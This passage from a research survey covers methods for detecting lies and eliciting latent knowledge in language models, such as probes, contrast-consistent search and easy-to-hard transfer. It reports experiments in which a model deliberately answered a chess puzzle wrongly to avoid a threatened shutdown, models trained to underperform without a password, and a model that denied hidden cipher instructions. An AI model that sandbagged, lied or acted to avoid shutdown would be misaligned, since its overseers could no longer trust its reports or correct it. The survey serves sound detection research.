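They also explain why the usual ways of eliciting beliefs from people don't carry over to models. One method is to pay a forecaster 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if an event happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't, where *x* is the probability she announced. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7 and only 70 cents if she announces 1, so she has a reason to be honest. But a language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. However, researchers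 can see and edit a model's activations, which they can't do with a person's thoughts. If they edit the activations that supposedly represent a belief and the model's output changes to match, that is evidence that the model uses that representation.

Smith and colleagues use a looser notion of belief, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had the belief, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to one. But behaviour alone may not show what a chatbot believes. We can infer animals' beliefs from their actions because we know roughly what they want, such as food and safety. We are unsure what goals a chatbot has, if any, and usually all it does is produce more text.

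*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program may "know" that one move is better than another, but no single stored quantity represents that fact. If a language model's beliefs were spread out like this, researchers might correctly label a belief from the model's behaviour and still have no single representation for a probe to detect.

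### Asking neutrally, then under pressure

Researchers still need labels to run experiments, and a common procedure is to compare a model's answers in two settings. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project of the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes, used it to build about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They worked in three steps:

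1. Ask the question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, and mark the answer as a possible lie if it contradicts the first.
3. Give the transcript and the background information, including the correct answer where there is one, to GPT-5, which removes doubtful cases.

In one chess puzzle, a model was told that it was a strong player and asked which of two moves led to mate. It chose correctly. When it was then told that a rating above 1,200 would lead to its permanent shutdown, it chose the other move.

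The third step changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% in tests of whether a model judges a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own. Comparing two answers can go wrong because models often answer partly at random. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time and pressure has no effect, it will still answer correctly the first time and wrongly the second 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). The first two steps would mark all of these cases as possible lies.

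GPT-5's review is an imperfect remedy, and Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it difficult to trust even their best labels. They compared GPT-5's verdicts with one human annotator's on about ten examples of each kind. The two agreed on all the examples where a model gave in to the user's opinion, 80% of the factual lies and 60% of the games. GPT-5's instructions also defined a lie partly as a conflict with the task's correct answer, with an exception for honest mistakes. The label therefore still depends partly on the truth and on GPT-5's judgment of which errors were honest.

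In the main result, the fine-tuned detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The detectors may have learned surface features of each setting, but the labels may also be wrong. If a persona changed what a model believed, some of the "lies" were sincere, and a detector could score well just by noticing that the context had changed.

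Researchers still use labels of this type. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

### Why some researchers still expect progress

Smith and colleagues don't consider the difficulties insurmountable. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, an Anthropic study, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) accept many of the difficulties but still use known falsehoods. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone and isn't considering the falsehood as it answers. They chose this definition because it covers exactly the false statements that someone could in principle detect with access to the model alone. If a model knows more than its overseers, comparing its statements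 with its own beliefs may be the best check available.

They agree that models don't always have coherent beliefs and that a contradiction between two contexts doesn't prove a lie, but they argue that researchers can often collect enough evidence in a particular case. One of their models did mathematics well only when the prompt contained a password. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model solved the problem at least 75% of the time with the password and its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points without it. Requiring repeated success makes the label less likely to reflect chance.

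Wang and colleagues then looked for signs that the model knew the answers it gave without the password were wrong. They showed it the transcripts and asked whether these contained false statements, and its scores had an AUROC of 0.87. When they had the model write the user's next message, it pointed out a mistake after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. They call their evidence significant but not definitive.

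The belief is easier to establish when the model acts on it. Wang and colleagues trained another model to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny that there were any such instructions. If the model follows a new encrypted instruction, it must have decoded the text, so its denial contradicts knowledge it has just used. This only works for facts that affect a model's behaviour, and many facts about the world would not affect it so clearly.

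Models that censor themselves provide natural examples. Marks, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese Qwen3 models that often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. Nobody trained these models to lie for an experiment, so their false answers may resemble real dishonesty more closely.

Detectors can score worse when researchers check a model's beliefs more carefully. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney (2026) built 13 models whose hidden beliefs showed up in their written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Every detector that used activations or the model's output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models instructed to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies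 and on honest answers), partly because the researchers had verified beliefs by looking for them in that reasoning. An accompanying post, also titled *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven earlier families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or conceal things. For most of these families, it found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about, so a detector's success or failure on them is hard to interpret.

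Some researchers would rather avoid labelling individual statements. In February 2026, about 25 researchers met at a workshop run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they agreed almost unanimously that anyone working on deception detection must explain how they establish ground truth. The evaluation they rated highest was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret task and another tries to catch the model.

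Smith and colleagues suggest games in which lying helps a player win. If two players are equally good, and one starts winning more often than the other after getting a lie detector, the detector is providing useful information. Nobody has to decide which statements were lies. But the detector could succeed by learning something about the game, such as which role a player has, since some roles give more reason to lie. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also trying it on related games.

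## Truth-finding without labels and the features it finds instead

Researchers can test a method's consistency without labels by checking whether it accepts both a statement and its negation. This works even on questions whose answers they can't check. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe to be consistent in this way. But features other than truth can also pass such a test, so passing it doesn't show that a probe tracks truth.

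### Contrast-consistent search step by step

The probe reads the centred activations of the two copies of a question and gives each copy a score between 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues interpret the scores as probabilities. *p*⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" copy is true, and *p*⁻ is the probability that the "No" copy is true. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

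- Consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²
- Confidence loss = [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the method adds a confidence loss to penalize this. Scoring both copies 0 would minimize the confidence loss, but then the consistency loss would be large.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
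|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The trained probe answers a question by averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which counts as "yes". Training starts from random weights and can produce different probes, so Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which can be computed without labels.

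The probe beat direct questions by four points on average, but the gap varied widely among the models, which all date from 2021 or earlier. With T5, a text model from Google, the probe scored 71.5% and direct questions 58.8%. With RoBERTa, from Facebook, the probe did slightly worse than direct questions (62.1% against 64.3%).

Burns and colleagues gave several reasons to think that their probes had found something like truth. Probes trained on one task often worked on others, and one trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on other datasets. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd question-and-answer pairs, such as one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They note, however, that correct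 answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the opening may have confused the model without causing it to imitate falsehoods.

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that skips the two losses. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the difference between the activations of the two copies. This averaged 70.1%, about one point less than contrast-consistent search. They took this as a sign that truth is salient, meaning that it shows up strongly in the activations compared with other features. But PCA does nearly as well while ignoring consistency between the two scores, so the consistency loss may be contributing very little.

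### Any yes-or-no feature attains the best possible loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can perfectly satisfy the two losses used in contrast-consistent search. This undermines the case for the method, which depends on few features other than truth being able to satisfy them.

Let *h* be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" copy the score *p*⁺ = *h* and the "No" copy the score *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Its losses are

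- Consistency loss = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0
- Confidence loss = [the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*]² = 0, because one of the two is always 0

Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's averaged answer is ½[*h* + (1 − (1 − *h*))] = *h*, which is just the value of the feature.

For example, let *h* be 1 if a question contains a digit and 0 otherwise. The probe then answers "yes" to "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and "no" to "Are cats mammals?" Both answers are wrong, but the loss is zero. The theorem shows that a rival to truth can be unrelated to it, unlike Levinstein and Herrmann's example, "true and commonly believed".

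Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem, which covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of yes-or-no answers, they can construct another probe that gives those answers with the same loss. The construction replaces both scores by 1 minus themselves wherever the original probe gives the unwanted answer. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no" and leaves the consistency loss at 0.01. To keep the confidence loss the same, they had to correct an asymmetry in the original formula, which rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1.

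Both theorems show that bad probes with a good loss exist as mathematical functions, but not that training will find one. A linear probe can detect only features that the model represents along some direction, and the model may have no direction for "contains a digit". Which of the available features the probe finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues point out that nothing in the theory makes the probe likely to find the model's knowledge, and they ran experiments to see what it finds in practice.

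### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues at Google used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and two 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, one fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest.

The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well until "Banana" or "Shed" was added to the end of each prompt, which reduced accuracy in Chinchilla to 50%, or chance. PCA and k-means clustering sorted the prompts by their last word instead. Contrast-consistent search gave mixed results over 50 runs that differed only in their random starting weights, and in many of them the probe separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Supervised probes still worked, so the information about the reviews was still in the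 activations.

But when the task was to identify the topic of a text, the right answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the distracting word, and PCA and k-means found the answer. Distractors also generally had less effect on the instruction-tuned T5.

Real datasets are unlikely to contain the words "banana" and "shed", so the next experiment used a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion. For the instruction-tuned T5, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not track opinions, because a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in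 the attached answer.

In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of a few short texts but never stated her view of the text in question. She identified every topic correctly except companies, which she got wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes in Chinchilla then misclassified new texts about companies, as Alice would have, but remained accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means were much less affected.

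The third experiment had a weaker effect but is more relevant to questions that no one can check. A random word is unrelated to truth, so even a few labels would reveal that a probe had learned to detect the word instead. Alice's view matches the truth on most topics and differs on one. If a researcher could check only texts about the other topics, a probe that had learned her view would pass, just as the human simulator passes on ordinary scenes from the vault.

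Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter consistency conditions would solve this. A more demanding test would probably exclude bananas and sheds, but the beliefs of a person, real or simulated, are also roughly consistent. They also disagree with Burns, who argued that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one is the model's own knowledge. Representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, so the list could be long.

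### How an irrelevant word gets through

It is odd that "Banana" can affect the probe at all. The word appears in both copies of a contrast pair, so it should cancel out when the probe compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Models seem to represent some combinations of two features along directions of their own. Suppose that one direction has the value +1 when "Yes" occurs with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed", and −1 in the other two cases:

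| Added word | Value in the "Yes" copy | Value in the "No" copy |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 |

The two copies of every question have opposite values, as the losses require. Half of the questions contain "Banana" and half contain "Shed", so the values average 0 over the "Yes" copies and 0 over the "No" copies. Contrast-consistent search subtracts these averages, which leaves the values unchanged. A probe along this direction answers "yes" to every question with "Banana" and "no" to every question with "Shed".

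Laurito and colleagues also explain why the probe favours salient features, which they define as directions with high variance. Let *X* and *Y* be the values of the two copies along some direction, with their averages already subtracted. The variance of the difference between them is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E(*X*²) + E(*Y*²) − 2E(*XY*)

where E stands for the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the copies have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction along which the pairs differ a lot therefore tends to have a low loss too. This would explain why PCA, which looks only for variance, often produces much the same probe.

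Their remedy is cluster normalization. They first average the two activations of each pair, which should remove whatever differs between the copies, including which of them is true. An algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages. Within each group, the researchers subtract the mean of the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy and the mean of the "No" copies from each "No" copy. In the toy example, the "Yes" copies in the "Banana" group all have the value +1, so subtracting their mean leaves 0. The subtraction preserves truth if each group contains questions with both answers. If every answer in a group were "no", truth would be as constant as the word, and the subtraction would remove it as well.

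Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on film reviews with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of each method against the true sentiment of the reviews, with a supervised probe for comparison.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Contrast-consistent search | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
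| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Contrast-consistent search | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The gains against random words also appeared when they averaged over six models. They could not reproduce the anti-capitalist Alice experiment in any of the three models they tried, because ordinary contrast-consistent search remained accurate there. They also found a milder effect from the stated opinion than Farquhar and colleagues had. Part of the original problem may therefore be specific to the models Google used.

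Cluster normalization corrects for distracting features without researchers having to identify them first. This is useful on real questions, where they may not know what the distractions are. But Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't separate what the model knows from what a simulated person knows.

### Consistency between opposite statements

One could also test a probe's consistency more thoroughly. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair a safe statement with a harmful one that contradicts it, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They attach "Yes" and "No" to both, which gives four scores. Their contradiction index measures how far the probe agrees with both statements or rejects both:

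CI = *p*(safe, Yes) × *p*(harmful, Yes) + *p*(safe, No) × *p*(harmful, No)

If the probe gives "Yes" 0.92 and "No" 0.08 for the safe statement, and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one, the index is 0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 ≈ 0.17. A second measure, polar consistency, tests whether the probe accepts one statement as strongly as it rejects the other.

Swapping the two statements' scores leaves the index at 0.17, so a probe that consistently scores the harmful statements higher looks as good as one that consistently scores the safe ones higher. The lesson of the first theorem also applies, because a probe could get ideal values on both measures without detecting harm. In one of the datasets, the two statements in a pair differ by the word "not", and a probe that detected only that word would score one statement high and the other low every time.

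Sadiekh and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Both measures changed a great deal in larger models, which shows that the probes were not responding to just any inserted token. The probes could still have been detecting the word "not", which the control can't exclude. Checking accuracy against labels can rule this out, because "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so a probe that detected only that word would have close to chance accuracy. Sadiekh and colleagues restricted their main analysis to cases in which the probe's accuracy against the labels was at least 0.625.

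Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The two measures are diagnostic, and they state that they did not aim to improve the probes. They also did not test them against distractions like Alice's opinion.

### Where labels enter a label-free method

Evaluations of methods that train without labels still use labels in several ways, including the accuracy threshold. The most visible is the choice of direction, meaning which of the probe's two groups of answers counts as "yes". Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues, chose whichever direction scored better against the labels.

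Choosing the better of a method's two readings can inflate its score only slightly. On 400 test questions, the usual number in the 2022 experiments, a method that guessed at random would average about 52% after this choice. The choice also takes few labels. If one reading is 90% accurate and the other 10%, a majority vote over five labelled questions picks the right one 99% of the time.

The labelled questions have to be ones that somebody can check, and the direction may differ on other questions, as it did when Poulis and colleagues moved their probe from plain to negated statements.

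Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups is "true" and which is "false". If two statements fall into different groups, one must be true and the other false, so the combined statement "both are true" must be false. The group in which the probe puts the combined statement is therefore the "false" group. They present this as possible in principle, and it requires a model that evaluates combined statements correctly. The method would also work for the beliefs of any character who reasons properly, so it could identify the "true" end of the axis for Alice without showing that the axis represents her beliefs.

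Researchers must also choose which layer's activations to read. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer, although they found that middle layers worked better in some models. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where contrast-consistent search performed best on ordinary mathematics problems. Laurito and colleagues used a layer three quarters of the way through the model because early experiments had shown that probes were more accurate in the later middle layers. All of these accuracy comparisons used labelled data.

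The accuracy of unsupervised methods can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Farquhar and colleagues tried three wordings on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The first only asked whether an answer was true, the second added instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and the third attributed those instructions to a Professor Smith. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were more accurate with either of the longer wordings. Laurito and colleagues found the same with Mistral-7B and a different dataset. The PCA probe scored 0.66 with the plain wording and 0.79 with the professor wording. Cluster normalization made no difference, and a supervised probe scored 0.81 with all three wordings.

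Someone with only the unlabelled questions could not tell that the professor was the better choice. The training loss would not help much, since any feature can give a perfect loss. Burns and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over about nine prompts per dataset, and their probes' accuracy varied only about half as much from prompt to prompt as the models' own answers did. But the average still depends on which prompts someone chose.

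Finally, researchers use labels to balance datasets. Burns and colleagues gave each dataset as many examples with one answer as with the other, and Farquhar and colleagues mostly did the same. When the answers can't be checked, researchers don't know the proportions and so can't balance them.

### Three difficulties that real questions may bring

Canavan and colleagues built their harder datasets around three difficulties:

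| Difficulty | Data | What the method should do | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another feature is more salient than truth | School mathematics solutions with an added cue; political statements; comments from news sites | Ignore the other feature | Llama 3.1 8B |
| One answer is much more common than the other in training | School mathematics solutions; sequences of computer commands | Still separate right from wrong, or safe from malicious | Llama 3.1 8B, and also 70B for the commands |
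| Some items have no answer the model could know | School mathematics solutions mixed with political value statements | Be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics | Llama 3.1 70B |

The methods included direct questions, contrast-consistent search, PCA, and an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers. They also included bootstrapped prompting, which has the model label some examples, shows it the results as worked examples, and repeats. This resembles internal coherence maximization, the fine-tuning method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, but takes less compute. Supervised methods with access to the labels showed what performance was achievable.

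In the mathematics task, a method had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. Canavan and colleagues added one of three salient cues to the prompts, each unrelated to which solution was correct. One cue was a remark that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the solutions at random. This tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a person regardless of the facts. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included this remark, and cluster normalization did not noticeably help contrast-consistent search or PCA. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when one solution had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when one was in the past or future tense.

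The political statements came from a fact-checking website, and each had labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. Almost all of them still did when the prompt was about accuracy. Similarly, on comments from news sites, most methods identified toxic comments about as well as sexually explicit ones, or better, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

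Canavan and colleagues infer that political leaning is more salient than accuracy, and toxicity more salient than explicitness. They did not measure salience separately, so "more salient" is partly a name for the result rather than an explanation of it. Still, the finding weakens the natural defence that a clearly worded question will direct these methods to the right feature, because a person who asks about accuracy can get answers that track political leaning.

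**Imbalanced training sets.** One version of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) that accompanies the paper, explains why imbalance should matter. Contrast-consistent search forces the "Yes" copies and the "No" copies to have the same average. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" copy is false and every "No" copy is true, so subtracting the averages should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording.

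The mathematics experiments only partly confirmed this. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, the methods did at least as well as with a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. Evidently, reasoning from a method's design doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on a particular dataset.

The sequences of computer commands were closer to a real safety problem. Other researchers had collected them from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in earlier experiments. The model carried out an ordinary task in the safe sequences, and in the malicious ones it also tried to download and run dummy malware. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, then measured how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

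When 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It learned only from number comparisons, so the balance of the command sequences couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B, where contrast-consistent search trained on balanced data reached 0.75. Someone who validated the probe on the 70B model and then used it on the 8B model would have lost most of its advantage over chance, and could not have discovered this without labels.

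Other features interfered even when the training set was balanced, and Canavan and colleagues mention answer length as one. The data may also contain an unintended cue. A weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones, so a method trained on these sequences could raise its score by recognizing the weaker model's style.

**Unanswerable items.** The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with statements such as the claim that the right to bear arms should be recognized as part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores and incorrect ones low scores, with the political statements in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this by a relative confidence:

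Relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(*μ*G − *μ*P)²]

Here *G* are the scores of the mathematics solutions, *P* are the scores of the political statements, and *μ*G and *μ*P are their averages. The measure is 1 if the political scores all equal the average mathematics score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. The last term penalizes a method that merely separates mathematics from politics.

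Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods had a relative confidence as high as 60%. Contrast-consistent search mostly learned to tell the two kinds of item apart. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal statements as correct. Canavan and colleagues concede that the mixture is unrealistic and that the sharp contrast between the two sources probably caused some of the failures. But a method that can't signal when a question is beyond the model would be hard to use on questions people can't check.

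### Ensembles and combined training

Canavan and colleagues also tested two ideas for improving the methods. One was to combine unsupervised and easy-to-hard training. An unsupervised method finds concepts that matter in the hard questions, and labels on easy questions might rule out the wrong concepts. The simplest version trains a probe to minimize the sum of the contrast-consistent loss on hard questions and a supervised loss on easy ones.

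The other was to use many probes together, in the hope that at least one had found truth. They took 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or successive directions from PCA, and added up their scores in one of two ways:

- Consensus weighting adds the probes one at a time. A probe counts positively if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise, so that probes pointing in opposite directions don't cancel out.
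- Easy-to-hard weighting gives more influence to probes that do well on the easy labelled set. The formula favours them steeply. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 there gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

The ensembles helped in some cases. PCA ensembles were the only methods that tracked accuracy more closely than political leaning on the fact-checked statements, but they failed, like most of the others, on the comments from news sites. Rescaling the probes to have equal influence worsened results on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer. Canavan and colleagues conclude that neither idea reliably overcomes the difficulties.

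Consensus weighting can work only if the probes that track truth outnumber or outweigh those that track something else, and a salient distraction makes that less likely. Easy-to-hard weighting needs easy questions that rule out the distraction. Number comparisons, for example, have no political leaning, so a probe that reacts to both truth and politics may still rank them perfectly.

The study did not test methods that fine-tune the model or consistency conditions stricter than those of contrast-consistent search. It also did not consider models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

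### Failures that nobody would notice

Without labels, Canavan and colleagues would have seen nothing unusual in the answers of a probe that had learned political leaning, because those answers would have been confident, consistent and in many cases right. The researchers give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. They warn that an inadequate method might go undetected until it failed catastrophically.

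They recommend testing new methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use. They warn that even a method that passes all of their own datasets could fail on a real task because of a difficulty nobody thought to include.

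## Transfer from easy questions to hard ones

Researchers test easy-to-hard transfer on questions with known answers. They sort the questions by difficulty, train a method on the easy ones and score it on the hard ones, whose labels they kept out of training. If accuracy holds up as the questions get harder, that might justify some trust in the method on questions slightly harder than any with labels.

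### Clean labels and faulty labels

Weak-to-strong training is similar, but its labels cover questions of every difficulty and come from a supervisor that gets some of them wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI fine-tuned strong language models on the answers of weaker ones. On 22 language datasets, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically closed about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. An extra training loss that favours confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. The students did much worse at predicting which chatbot reply people prefer.

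In the podcast episode *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, host Daniel Filan asked Hase, who led one of the main studies of easy-to-hard transfer, how that setting relates to weak-to-strong training. Hase imagined a labeller who gives a probability to each of four possible answers. She writes 1, 0, 0, 0 for an easy question and 0.25 four times for one that baffles her. Keeping only the questions she is sure about gives easy-to-hard training, while keeping all of them, with her best guesses as labels, gives weak-to-strong training.

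A model that trains for too long on faulty labels starts to copy the faults. Burns and colleagues saw this on their language datasets, where they could identify the best time to stop only with correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds that relate the strong model's error to the weak model's, and also recommends against excessive training. Hase told Filan that he did not have this problem when training on easy questions with clean labels; more training data kept improving results on hard questions.

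Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments may be easier than the real problem. First, their strong models had probably never learned to represent the quirks of a small language model, so they could not easily imitate it. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, which would make it much easier for them to imitate a human supervisor, as the human simulator does. Second, the training text was written by people and contains human-level answers to many of the test questions. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit.

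### What makes a question hard

Every such experiment needs a way to rank questions by difficulty, and the choice of measure matters. This table uses invented figures to show how the hardest question can be different under each of four reasonable measures.

| Question | School grade | Reasoning steps | People who get it wrong | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | 10 | 1 | 40% | 0.1 |
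| Ann buys 3 packs of 6 pencils, gives 4 away and splits the rest between 2 friends. How many does each get? | 4 | 3 | 15% | 0.4 |
| A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 7 | 2 | 70% | 0.05 |
| How often does the letter "e" occur in this paragraph? | 1 | 1 | 25% | 1.6 |

The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. A loss of 1.6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.2, and a loss of 0.05 to about 0.95.

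Real measures of difficulty also disagree. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used seven, including school grade, an expert's rating, the number of reasoning steps and a score based on how smaller models perform on the question, and found fairly low correlations between them. Hase told Filan that one reason is that exam writers put easy and hard questions in every grade's test so they can rank the pupils. The chess site Lichess uses a measure based on human errors. It treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the puzzle and the player, so a puzzle that strong players fail gets a high rating.

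Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ignored human opinion and estimated difficulty from the recorded answers of thousands of language models. They used item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that a model of ability *θ* solves a question of difficulty *β* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

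A model with ability 1 solves a question of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time, and one of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time. The resulting ranking correlated weakly with most human measures of difficulty. Its correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on grade-school mathematics problems but −0.08 on competition mathematics.

The interesting questions for latent knowledge methods are hard for people and easy for the model. Ranking questions by human difficulty approximates whether people can label them. Ranking them by model difficulty is closer to measuring whether the model has any knowledge to elicit, so a method that fails on the hardest questions in that ranking may fail only because the model can't answer them.

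### From third grade to college

Hase and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, with school science questions, high-school and college science questions, trivia that requires several facts, and mathematics word problems. They supervised the model in three ways: by putting up to ten solved examples in the prompt, by training a linear probe on its activations, and by lightly fine-tuning it. Then they calculated how much of the benefit of hard labels the easy labels had provided:

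Supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions, after training on easy labels, no labels or hard labels. The percentages are not comparable with those of Burns and colleagues, who used the weak supervisor's accuracy as the baseline. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model scores 70% untrained, 75% after imperfect supervision and 80% after training on correct hard labels. Imperfect supervision then recovers 15 of 20 points (75%) measured from the supervisor's score, but 5 of 10 points (50%) measured from the untrained model's.

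With solved examples in the prompt, easy supervision recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The uncertainty varied a great deal:

| Hard test questions | Number | Gap recovered | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science, by grade | 1,588 | 96% | ±10 points |
| College science | 603 | 97% | ±59 points |
| Trivia with many reasoning steps | 427 | 72% | ±93 points |
| Mathematics with many reasoning steps | 333 | 79% | ±60 points |

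Hase and colleagues call these results statistically significant, but the college and trivia figures miss the usual 5% threshold (*p* = 0.079 for both). The college figure is uncertain partly because examples improved accuracy so little. Over high-school and college questions together, the model answered 48% correctly without examples and 57% with examples of all difficulties, so noise of a point or two is a large share of the gap. A recovery of 97% means only that hard labels would hardly have helped more, not that the answers were reliable.

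Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. For college questions, high-school examples were about as good as college ones, while eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. Model size made little difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters. In the experiment by Canavan and colleagues, however, a probe for number comparisons transferred much better in the larger of two models.

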